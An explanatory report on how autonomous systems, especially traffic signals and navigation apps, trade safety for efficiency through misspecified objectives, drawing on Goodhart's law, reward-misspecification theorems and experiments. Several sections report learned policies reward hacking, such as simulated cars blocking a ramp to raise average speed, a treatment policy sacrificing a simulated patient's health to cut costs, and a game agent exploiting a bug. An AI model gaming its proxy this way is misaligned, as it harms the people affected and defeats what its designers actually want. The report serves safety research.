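# Unintended consequences of autonomous AI systems: how a well-meant objective can trade safety for efficiency

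## What counts as an unintended consequence of an autonomous system?

An unintended consequence is an outcome that the person acting did not aim at. Autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each step, can produce such outcomes when a designer states a goal in a form that software can score. The software finds the actions that score best, and those actions can damage something the designer left out of the score.

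Suppose a city wants fewer deaths and injuries at its junctions. Its engineers know that stop-and-start traffic causes rear-end collisions, so they install adaptive signal control (traffic lights whose timing changes with measured demand) and set it to keep vehicles moving. Delays fall, partly because the system gives pedestrians less time to cross. More pedestrians get hurt as a result, even though everyone involved meant well and the software did what its settings specified.

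The *objective* is what people build or train a system to achieve, stated so that they can score success. For the city's traffic lights, it is the least possible delay per vehicle. In a learning system, a *reward function* turns each outcome or step into a number that the system tries to maximise. The lights might lose a point for every second that a car stands still. The *true objective* is what the designers and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. In this case, they want people to cross town unhurt and in reasonable time. Delay is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, chosen because detectors can count waiting cars every second while a junction may go months without a serious crash. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation, such as holding a green light while more than five cars are approaching.

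A *side effect* is a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises, as when the new timings push a queue back into a street beside a school where nobody measures it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true objective. For example, the lights could bring vehicle delay on a main road close to zero by almost never letting pedestrians cross. The same injury to a pedestrian would be a side effect if the city wanted fast traffic, but a result of reward hacking if it wanted safety and used delay as a proxy.

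*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each action. Traffic lights that retime themselves are more autonomous than software that sends an engineer a proposed timing plan. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, describes a range from human operation through shared control to full automation. It counts intelligent traffic management and self-driving cars among the systems that highly trained operators may be unable to understand or predict, and in which they may even be unable to intervene.

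### From Merton to machine learning

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the general problem in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action. He gave five causes. People act in ignorance of facts that affect the result. They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want the immediate result so badly that they consider no other, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They hold basic values that require an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. For example, a navigation app forecasts that a side street will be clear, so drivers turn into it and fill it. Merton was writing about people and institutions, but his causes apply to software designers with little change. The third, for instance, applies to an engineer under pressure to shorten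 queues.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, raised a similar worry about machines that learn. Wiener pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, then imagined such a machine learning to fight a war. It would have to learn from a war game because there could not be enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

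Wiener wrote that anyone using a machine that people cannot efficiently interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A wrong purpose does limited damage if an operator can see the result and stop the machine in time. Wiener doubted that operators always could, since a machine may act faster than people can work out what it is doing.

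*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the subject into modern machine learning and set much of its vocabulary. It defines an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the system may err because it learned from too little or unrepresentative data. More data and better learning help with that last problem but not with a wrong objective, which leads to harm even if the system learns perfectly.

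"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates side effects with a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list every breakable thing in a large environment. Worse, an objective that covers only part of the environment gives no weight to the rest, so a system may cause a large disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on its task. If the system controlling the city's traffic lights gives no weight to pedestrian crossing time, for example, it may cut that time to save a tenth of a second per car.

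To illustrate reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so could earn it by shutting its eyes. Another robot, scored on how much bleach it uses because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, might pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes, such as goals that sensors can observe only in part, which make the right objective hard to choose. They therefore rejected the view that the failures only show careless design and can be fixed case by case. Their argument rested largely on thought experiments, and they allowed that in the relatively simple systems of 2016 such problems might not arise, or might be easy to correct.

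### Objective, malfunction, misuse or accepted trade-off

When someone gets hurt at a junction with automated lights, there are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

The harm may follow from the objective, when the system works as specified but the specification omits something that matters. It may come from a malfunction, in which some part departs from its specification, as when a detector freezes or a programming error makes traffic lights show green in both directions. It may come from deliberate misuse, such as a resident filing false crash reports so that a navigation app sends cars down somebody else's street. Or it may result from a trade-off that someone knowingly accepted, as when a council keeps a higher speed limit although it knows a lower one would prevent some injuries.

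A harm comes from the objective rather than a malfunction if it would still occur with every component working perfectly. Yu and colleagues define a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, and a fault as a hazardous event in which some element of the system operates in an undesired way. By these definitions, a badly chosen objective can create a hazard while every component works, and engineers who look only for broken parts will miss it. In Atlanta, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly circled residential streets, with near misses involving pets. The OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Safety Concerns in Atlanta Neighborhood* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes this to a routing glitch. The circling does look like a malfunction, because even a crude measure of a good route would not reward going round the same block.

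The accepted trade-off needs more care, because every road system gives up some safety for travel time, and only removing the traffic would remove all the risk. In *When Accidents Become Design Choices*, a philosophical study of navigation software, Lorente Martínez writes of route planning that taking every car off the road would end congestion and accidents, but would dismantle the problem without solving it. Yu and colleagues also assume that policymakers responsible for roads and signals must balance safety against efficiency and costs to society. A traffic system can therefore be less safe than it could be without having failed. It fails when it makes a trade that nobody chose and that the people responsible or affected would not endorse if they saw it. A council may decide, after a public argument, that shorter journeys justify a somewhat riskier crossing, but the trade made by the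 city's lights came from a tuning process and was never put to the council.

An unintended consequence can still be anticipated, though people often use "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Frank de Zwart pointed out that social scientists had largely replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended", and had thereby lost sight of consequences that people foresee but do not want. A planner who raises a speed limit, for example, can expect more crashes without intending any. "We never meant this" is therefore a weak defence, since someone may have foreseen the harm and gone ahead.

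Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, also criticize the 2016 paper for discussing harms as accidents, which assumes a well-meaning designer who is surprised by the system. They argue that those who control a system sometimes knowingly set priorities that conflict with the interests of people with less influence. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. In their case studies of fatal crashes and a failed medical tool, a technical malfunction was seldom the whole official explanation, which usually involved how companies and users behaved around the technology. They chose a few cases to illustrate their argument, so their findings don't show how common each cause is. The findings do give a good reason to ask who benefited from a harm before classifying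 it as unintended.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They group risks by which party, if any, has bad intent, because that determines the defence. Misalignment requires that the system knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent, though they use "know" very broadly. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. A structural risk arises among many people, organisations or systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Harm from a flawed objective could fall into any of the last three areas, depending on what the system represents about the world and how many others are involved. Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

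### A bug or a badly set objective?

An invented incident report from an online forum shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an unintended consequence. In it, a company releases four changes to its navigation app: a slightly stronger preference for routes with few turns, a traffic model that includes crashes reported on social media, more aggressive routing away from expected congestion, and fewer alternative routes on the screen. Tests on past and simulated traffic look good, and most users like each change on its own.

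Seven collisions occur within half an hour on an icy road out of a ski resort. The obvious detour is a county road that gets little winter maintenance but is about 19 miles shorter than the next best route. The navigation app lists the county road's capacity as 400 vehicles an hour and checks that no collision diverts more than that. But it checks each collision separately, so seven collisions can divert 2,800 vehicles an hour. Over two hours, 5,000 vehicles turn onto the county road. A 14-mile jam forms, and hundreds of people spend the night stuck in the snow. The road has no mobile reception, so the app does not detect the jam and keeps sending cars.

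Much of this is a plain bug. The developers meant to set a sensible limit of 400 vehicles an hour on that road, but their code enforced a different one. If the code had added up the diversions before checking the limit, the flow would have been a seventh of what the software allowed, and the enormous jam probably would not have formed.

Even with that repair, the app would still send up to 800 vehicles in two hours onto a badly maintained winter road where a driver in trouble cannot phone for help, because it fills the shorter route until the listed capacity runs out. Capacity was a poor proxy for how much traffic the road could take in snow. That remaining danger follows from the objective. The cars were on that road because of the objective, and the counting error explains the size of the disaster.

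Shah and colleagues would probably call the whole case a mistake. They give a similar example, in which an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce mistakes drastically. The invented company did test, and it monitored the diversions from each collision, but it did not measure all the diversions combined. This supports Raji and Dobbe's argument that errors in engineering practice deserve as much attention as flaws in the formal objective.

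Real navigation apps have drawn similar complaints. Segarra (2018), in *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes*, reported that residents of one of the steepest roads in Los Angeles blamed the apps for a series of crashes there. According to the AI Incident Database's *Waze Navigates Motorists into Wildfires*, Waze directed California drivers into the Skirball fire of 2017 as they tried to escape. An app that looks for fast routes can favor a road that is empty because of a fire. The database's *Waze Allegedly Frequently Routed Drivers through the Town of Los Gatos* describes residents' complaints that weekend beach traffic clogged their only escape route from a wildfire. The Los Angeles and Los Gatos cases rest on residents' allegations, and none of the three reports establishes how many crashes or injuries the apps caused.

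The mechanism behind the complaints about side streets is clearer than their scale. As Lorente Martínez explains, a route planner gives each stretch of road a weight and finds the path with the lowest total for one driver. It treats everyone else's traffic as a fixed condition, like a one-way street, and ignores how the driver's detour affects others. He cites an experiment by Aya Kojima and colleagues in which some navigation systems encouraged drivers to leave congested main roads for narrow residential streets, which the researchers believe puts pedestrians at higher risk of accidents. This can happen without any component failing and without much formal autonomy, since the software only makes suggestions. A recommendation that thousands of drivers follow at once can have much the same effect as direct control, although Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only recommend have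 limited power to do harm.

A harm of this sort can also change category over time. The first detour through a quiet street may surprise the developers, but after years of complaints the same detour is hard to call unanticipated. Leaving the software alone then starts to look like a trade-off that the company has accepted on behalf of residents who never agreed to it. Jane Macfarlane, who researches urban traffic, told Communications of the ACM that she knew of no change to the routing software to deal with the problem. Connecticut state legislator Mitch Bolinsky introduced a bill to prohibit navigation apps from proposing routes that divert heavy traffic from commuter roads onto local ones. The bill was still in committee when the magazine reported on it.

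## How can a system built for safer traffic end up giving safety away?

A system can give safety away through ordinary arithmetic, without any fault in its software. Suppose the city's adaptive lights control a junction that carries 20,000 vehicles a day. In each signal cycle, the software can shorten the time pedestrians get to cross and the clearance time, when every direction has a red light so that the junction can empty. Shortening them saves an average of 1 second per vehicle and raises injury crashes from 2.0 to 2.4 a year. These numbers and the prices that follow are invented.

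Saving one second for each of 20,000 vehicles a day adds up to 7.3 million seconds a year, or about 2,028 hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $40,556. If an injury crash costs society $200,000, the extra 0.4 crashes cost $80,000 a year. The change would lose the city $39,444 a year, so the controller should not make it.

Now suppose someone set the crash penalty in the reward function at $50,000, perhaps by adding up repair and hospital bills and leaving out pain and disability. The extra crashes then take only $20,000 off the score, so the change appears to gain $20,556 a year and the controller adopts it. The break-even penalty is $40,556 divided by 0.4, or about $101,400 a crash. A designer who chose $100,000 might believe they had taken safety seriously, but the controller would still adopt the more dangerous timings.

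### How the invented prices compare with official ones

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) publishes dollar values for calculations like this one because it asks applicants for some of its grants to compare a project's benefits with its costs. USDOT's 2026 slides, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, value an hour of travel at $21.80 per person and assume 1.52 people per vehicle, or about $33 per vehicle-hour. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the same federal value for personal travel and $37.20 per vehicle-hour for trucks and business travel. At $33, the time saved at the invented junction is worth about $67,200 a year, and the break-even penalty rises to about $168,000. A penalty of $200,000 still leads to a refusal, but the margin shrinks from $39,444 to about $12,800.

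The price of a crash depends heavily on how badly it hurts people. For deaths, USDOT uses the value of a statistical life, which converts what people will pay for small reductions in risk into a price per death avoided. That value is $13.7 million in 2024 dollars and $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. For injuries, Alaska DOT&PF's *KABCO Values Effective April 1, 2024* gives $112,000 for a possible injury, $234,000 for a minor one and $1.2 million for a serious one, based on an older federal value of life. The invented $200,000 therefore falls between a possible injury and a minor one.

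If each extra crash at the junction caused one possible injury and nothing worse, the extra crashes would cost $44,800 a year. That is less than the $67,200 of time saved, so the official prices would favour the shorter crossing time. They would favour the longer one if slightly more than one in twenty of those crashes caused a serious injury instead. At 0.4 extra crashes a year, that is one more serious injury in about 49 years. One extra death in about 610 years would also cancel the benefit. So the right decision can depend on injuries or deaths so rare that the engineer responsible for the junction may never see one there.

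Even the severity of a recorded injury is partly an estimate. FMCSA (2026), the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, converts injuries from a five-point scale to a seven-point one before pricing them. The invented sum also leaves out the time pedestrians lose when they miss the shorter signal and have to wait for the next one. USDOT tells applicants to subtract negative outcomes from a project's benefits and notes that they may need to include time lost by other kinds of traveller.

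Official prices let people dispute a trade between safety and travel time, unlike a penalty hidden in a controller's settings, though the prices don't prove that the trade is fair. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* acknowledges that safety rules sometimes slow travel and gives this as one reason to value time carefully.

### The wrong weight, the wrong scope and the wrong concept

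A bad penalty is only one way a reward function can go wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort flawed reward functions into three kinds in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In misweighting, the reward covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. In an error of scope, it covers them over too small an area or too short a period. In an ontological error, it uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of average journey time. Those two measures diverged when the researchers trained simulated cars to merge onto a highway.

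All three can occur at the invented junction. The real effect of the shorter crossing time is a loss of $39,444 a year in every row of this table.

| Reward function | Time saved | Safety entry | Net score | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +$40,556 | −$80,000 | −$39,444 | Refuse |
| Wrong weight: $50,000 a crash | +$40,556 | −$20,000 | +$20,556 | Adopt |
| Wrong scope: main road only | +$40,556 | −$20,000 | +$20,556 | Adopt |
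| Wrong concept: hard braking | +$40,556 | +$40,000 | +$80,556 | Adopt |

The weight error is common in research on self-driving cars that learn by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher score. Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash under each function before staying parked would score better, a break-even point much like the one for the junction. At all nine break-even points, the car would crash at least as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The functions came from research papers, one of them about a racing game, so the finding does not show how companies program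 the cars they sell.

For the scope error, suppose the score covers only the main road. Only 0.1 of the 0.4 extra crashes happen there, and the rest happen on the side street. Even with the correct $200,000 penalty, the score falls by only $20,000 and the controller adopts the change. The penalty would have to exceed about $405,600 to prevent this. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. USDOT (2024) describes a similar problem in its guidance for grant applicants. Widening a highway may cut emissions per mile on the widened stretch but encourage enough extra driving across the network to cancel the gain. USDOT therefore asks applicants to assess significant effects beyond the project's limits.

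The concept error is harder to repair. Suppose the designer counts hard braking because injury crashes are too rare to guide the system. The junction has 10,000 hard stops and 2 injury crashes a year, so the designer assigns $40 to each hard stop, which gives the right total of $400,000. Longer green lights for vehicles mean fewer drivers have to stop, and hard braking falls to 9,000 a year. The score shows a safety gain of $40,000 in a year when injury crashes rise by a fifth. A driver who turns into a pedestrian without braking adds nothing to the count. Raising the penalty would fix the weight error, but it makes this error worse, because at $80 per hard stop the false gain doubles to $80,000.

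### Goodhart's law

The braking example illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Hard braking stopped being a good measure of danger once reducing it became the target. Before the software was rewarded for reducing it, a junction with little hard braking may well have been safer. The reward favours any light timings that reduce hard braking, including those that do nothing for safety.

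David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which could affect the junction. If the software compares hundreds of timing plans, the one with the least recorded braking probably ranks first partly by luck. The link between braking and crashes may also not hold at extreme settings that nobody has studied. Braking and crashes may share a cause, such as cars and pedestrians using the same space at the same time, in which case reducing braking would not remove the danger. Finally, people who want a particular result may manipulate the measure, as when someone sends false crash reports to a navigation app.

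Trading safety for speed is not always an instance of the law. Knox and colleagues distinguish between things people want for their own sake and behaviour that merely tends to go with good results. Fuel savings and fewer collisions are both real benefits, so a system with the right weights can trade some of one for the other and leave people better off overall. But staying in the centre of the lane is only a habit of good drivers, and a system that maximises it can raise its score while leaving people worse off.

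### Why delay dominates learning when crashes are rare

So far, the controller has been given the number of crashes each timing plan would cause. A learning system may have to estimate that number from experience, and almost all the data it collects at a junction is about delay. It gets 7.3 million delay readings a year, one from each passing vehicle, but even the more dangerous timings lead to only about one injury crash for every three million vehicles.

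With the correct penalty, the shorter crossing time saves about half a cent of time per vehicle but adds about one cent in expected crash costs. Every vehicle saves time, while the losses come from rare injury crashes that cost $200,000 each. On more than 99 days out of 100 there is no injury crash, so the new timings look like a pure improvement.

Correcting that impression from crash records would take a very long time. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, there is a 52% chance that the first year of the new timings will bring no more injury crashes than the year before. A standard statistical test would need around 215 years of records under each timing plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2.0 to 2.4 injury crashes a year. A change in delay is much easier to detect. If individual delays vary by around 20 seconds, and one day's traffic is much like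 another's, two days of data are enough to detect a change of one second. Pooling records from a hundred similar junctions would cut the time needed to detect the rise in crashes to about two years under each plan.

When a crash does happen, the system also has to work out which of its earlier choices contributed. Knox and colleagues describe this problem in driving, where much of the information about whether a trip went well arrives only at the end. Designers often respond by adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good driving. Knox and colleagues found this in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

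Designers also have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A car that is still learning crashes often, and under a heavy penalty it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but object to keeping the penalty low permanently. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. When crashes are rare, designers are drawn to two of the errors described above, using substitute measures that occur more often and choosing weights that are easier to learn from.

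The rarity of crashes does not by itself prevent a system from learning the correct answer, because its averages would become accurate with enough experience. A designer can also include a predicted crash rate in the score instead of waiting for crashes, but the system's decisions can then only be as good as that prediction.

### A theorem about what the objective leaves out

Any objective will probably leave something out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare reward functions with contracts, which cannot spell out what to do in every situation. They argue that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem and not merely a result of poor engineering. Workers fill many of the gaps in their contracts by considering what their community regards as wrong. A signal engineer with a bonus for cutting delay would probably not halve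 the crossing time outside a school, even if the bonus scheme never mentioned children. Software has no such restraint unless someone builds it in.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when leaving something out of an objective must end badly, whatever the particular numbers. In their model, the state of the world, s, consists of L attributes that people value, such as short journeys, safe crossings and quiet side streets, and people's utility, U, rises with each one. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and C also rises with each attribute. The system receives a proxy that rises with each of J attributes, where J < L, and keeps changing the world until it gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score available.

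The first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose some missing attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy score would rise, so the process could not have been finished.

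At the junction, the resource might be a 90-second signal cycle shared by vehicles and pedestrians. If the score counts only green time for vehicles, each second taken from pedestrians raises it, so the controller keeps cutting the crossing time until it reaches the minimum the equipment allows. That minimum may still give pedestrians long enough to cross safely.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. First, the set of feasible states above any chosen level of utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when returns diminish in a suitable way, so that each further gain in one attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

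In the proof, the feasible states with at least a given level of utility, however low, form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. If a missing attribute has room to fall, lowering it slightly from that state allows an increase in an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set, and its utility is below the chosen level. A system that keeps raising its proxy score eventually passes the best score in the set, so its utility also falls below that level. This argument works for any level, so the eventual loss has no limit if the missing attribute can fall without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that without compactness, some proxy and some path of optimisation allow utility to keep returning to an acceptable level.

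The theorem allows for early improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a content recommendation system that has four valued attributes, only two of which are in the proxy. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the designer chooses. A city that judged its new lights by their early results could see real improvement and miss the later decline.

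### How well the theorem fits real traffic

Traffic systems have limited resources, since a second of green for one road is usually a second of red for another. Their objectives are also usually incomplete. Knox and colleagues list collisions, time, legality, fuel, wear, passengers' comfort and effects on outsiders among the things that a reward for driving might need to include. But the theorem covers only attributes that the objective omits, so it applies fairly directly to a score that leaves out the side street. It does not apply to one that counts crashes at $50,000 each, where the arithmetic already explains the harm.

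Another assumption of the model is that giving up a little of any missing attribute always allows more of what the proxy measures. Crossing time and green time do trade off this way, but crashes fit the assumption less well, because a serious crash can close the junction and cause the delay that the system is meant to avoid. A controller that plans far enough ahead would therefore have some incentive to prevent crashes even if its score didn't include them, though a minor injury that blocked nobody would still not affect the score.

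The assumptions about optimisation fit real traffic control least well. Real controllers choose from a limited range of timings, and someone may have fixed a minimum crossing time, which is a simple form of constrained optimisation. The system then can't shorten crossings below that minimum, so its safety depends largely on whether that person chose well. Engineers can also revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision removes the guarantee of eventual harm, and that it can guarantee improvement if the system wastes no resources, the proxy always covers what people currently care about most, and the world changes slowly compared with the time people take to react. The last condition is doubtful here because timings can change overnight, while crashes are so rare that evidence about injuries takes years to accumulate.

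In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when a system can choose among all possible policies, including partly random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two scores every policy the same. Even a proxy that includes every relevant factor can therefore be hackable if its weights are wrong enough to change the ranking. The proof shows that some change in policy would raise the score and lower the true reward, but not that a system will find it, and useful unhackable proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to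 fall. The rule requires a known limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, which a city would struggle to supply if it had never measured what its delay score leaves out.

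## Do learning systems make this trade when trained on flawed objectives?

The theorems above show that a flawed score can rise while the true objective suffers, but not that a real learning system would find a policy that causes this. In 2022, Pan and colleagues looked for such policies using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that earn more reward. They trained each system on a proxy reward that they had deliberately made wrong, then scored its behaviour with another reward that they had designated as the true one.

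### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

In a traffic simulator, the system controlled the acceleration of a few self-driving cars. The simulated human drivers around them went as fast as they could but slowed when they got too close to the car in front. In an epidemic simulator that used data from Austin, Texas, the system chose each day whether to tighten, relax or keep social-distancing rules. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it chose an insulin dose every five minutes. The remaining simulator was Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

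Each policy was a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the same proxy, using size as a rough measure of capability because larger networks can represent more complicated policies. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

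| Simulator | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the shift sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
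| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalty for health costs too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Points scored with smooth movement | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No | No |
| Atari | Same | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Low cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

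The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. It fell for only one of the four proxies with a wrong weight, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area. The researchers chose these nine proxies themselves, so the proportions don't show how often flawed rewards cause harm in practice.

They also chose the true rewards, which matters a good deal in the diabetes case, where they took the viewpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. The larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and 32 cents for a unit of insulin, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. In the epidemic case, a larger network tightened the rules before many people fell ill, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost points because strict rules without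 visible illness may cause public unrest. Someone who cared mainly about health might prefer the larger network in both simulations.

### Why larger networks stopped the merging car

The traffic result is harder to dispute. Cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and the system controls the self-driving cars among them. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy measures the average speed of all the cars. The smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. The larger ones learned to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic didn't have to make room for them. This raised the average speed, but the average journey took much longer because of the stopped cars.

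An invented example shows how average speed and average journey time can rise together. Suppose 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp each have 1,000 metres to cover. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, the other 18 drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. Average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second. But if the ramp cars take five minutes to arrive, the average journey time rises from 50 to 66 seconds. A stopped car can lower the average speed only so far, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time keeps growing for as long as it stands there.

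In this experiment, a learning system delayed a few road users for a small gain to many others because the proxy gave little weight to those delays. A controller rewarded only for average vehicle speed could treat pedestrians the same way, but that is an inference from the experiment, not a result. None of the traffic rewards counted crashes, so the experiment did not test whether a learning system would give up safety for speed.

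Once the networks passed a certain size, their behaviour changed abruptly, with the proxy score rising quickly and the true reward dropping. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. They conclude that extrapolating from smaller systems is not enough to predict what larger ones will do, since results below the threshold show little sign of the change.

The networks were tiny. The one the researchers treated as trustworthy for the average-speed proxy had a single layer of four units. Not all of the larger networks failed. One of the researchers compared the true rewards of 23 policies trained on average speed and classed 7 as problematic.

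Size is also an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues tried three others, each in one simulator. In the traffic simulator, giving the system finer control of acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, giving the system better information about infections through more testing slightly lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one. Larger networks had done no harm with that kind of proxy, so testing a proxy against only one measure of capability can miss a problem.

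More capability sometimes raised the true score as well. The Atari networks that lost points for shooting flew more skilfully as they got larger, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints. A few instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on.

### Why a positive correlation gave little protection

A designer might test a proxy by checking whether it rises and falls with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 simulated runs, for networks that had barely started training and for networks at their highest proxy score. The correlation was positive in most cases, but reward hacking still occurred.

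The highway merge is not an example of this, because average speed and the true reward were negatively correlated there. The proxies most strongly correlated with the true reward showed no reward hacking, but a positive correlation alone did not rule it out.

The test is limited because a correlation covers only the situations that a particular policy encounters. In ordinary traffic, cars don't stop on the ramp to help the cars on the highway, so average speed and journey time usually improve together. Training can then lead the system into situations that the calculation didn't include. Pan and colleagues measured lower correlations after training than near its start.

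Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much protection a correlation can give. They start from a reference policy, such as ordinary driving, and compare a newly trained policy with it. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. Let D measure how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions, with D = 0 if they behave identically. The change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

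r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

The term r × g is the improvement the correlation predicts. The other term is the most the new policy could lose through the part of the true reward that the proxy does not track.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the new policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If its behaviour has changed little, with D = 2, the formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.46. If its behaviour has changed a lot, with D = 10, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.41. If it enters situations the reference policy never encounters, the possible loss has no limit. These are worst cases, and a large change in behaviour may still be an improvement. But the further training moves a system from the behaviour on which the correlation was measured, the less a high correlation tells us about whether the true reward has improved.

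### What later experiments found

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) reused three of the four simulators. The self-driving cars again blocked the ramp when they were rewarded for average speed. When the objective left out the political cost of epidemic rules, the system kept the rules strict even at low infection rates.

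The researchers also reversed the diabetes experiment, so that the proxy measured the cost of treatment and the true reward measured the patient's health. The trained policy sacrificed the patient's health to keep costs low. This example is closer to the subject of this report than the highway merge, because the system gave up a person's safety for an efficiency that its designers had trained it to pursue. However, the patient was simulated, and the researchers deliberately chose a flawed proxy.

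Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were mainly trying to repair such rewards. Their method collects preferences between runs of the trained policy and runs of a reference policy, then uses them to learn a correction to the reward. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the results do not show how well the method works with human judges. Policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all three simulators and in a small gardening game.

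The researchers then continued training on the repaired rewards. Results held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic simulators but eventually got worse in the diabetes simulator. More optimisation lowered the true reward only where the repaired reward still contained an error that further training could exploit and that had not shown up in the earlier results.

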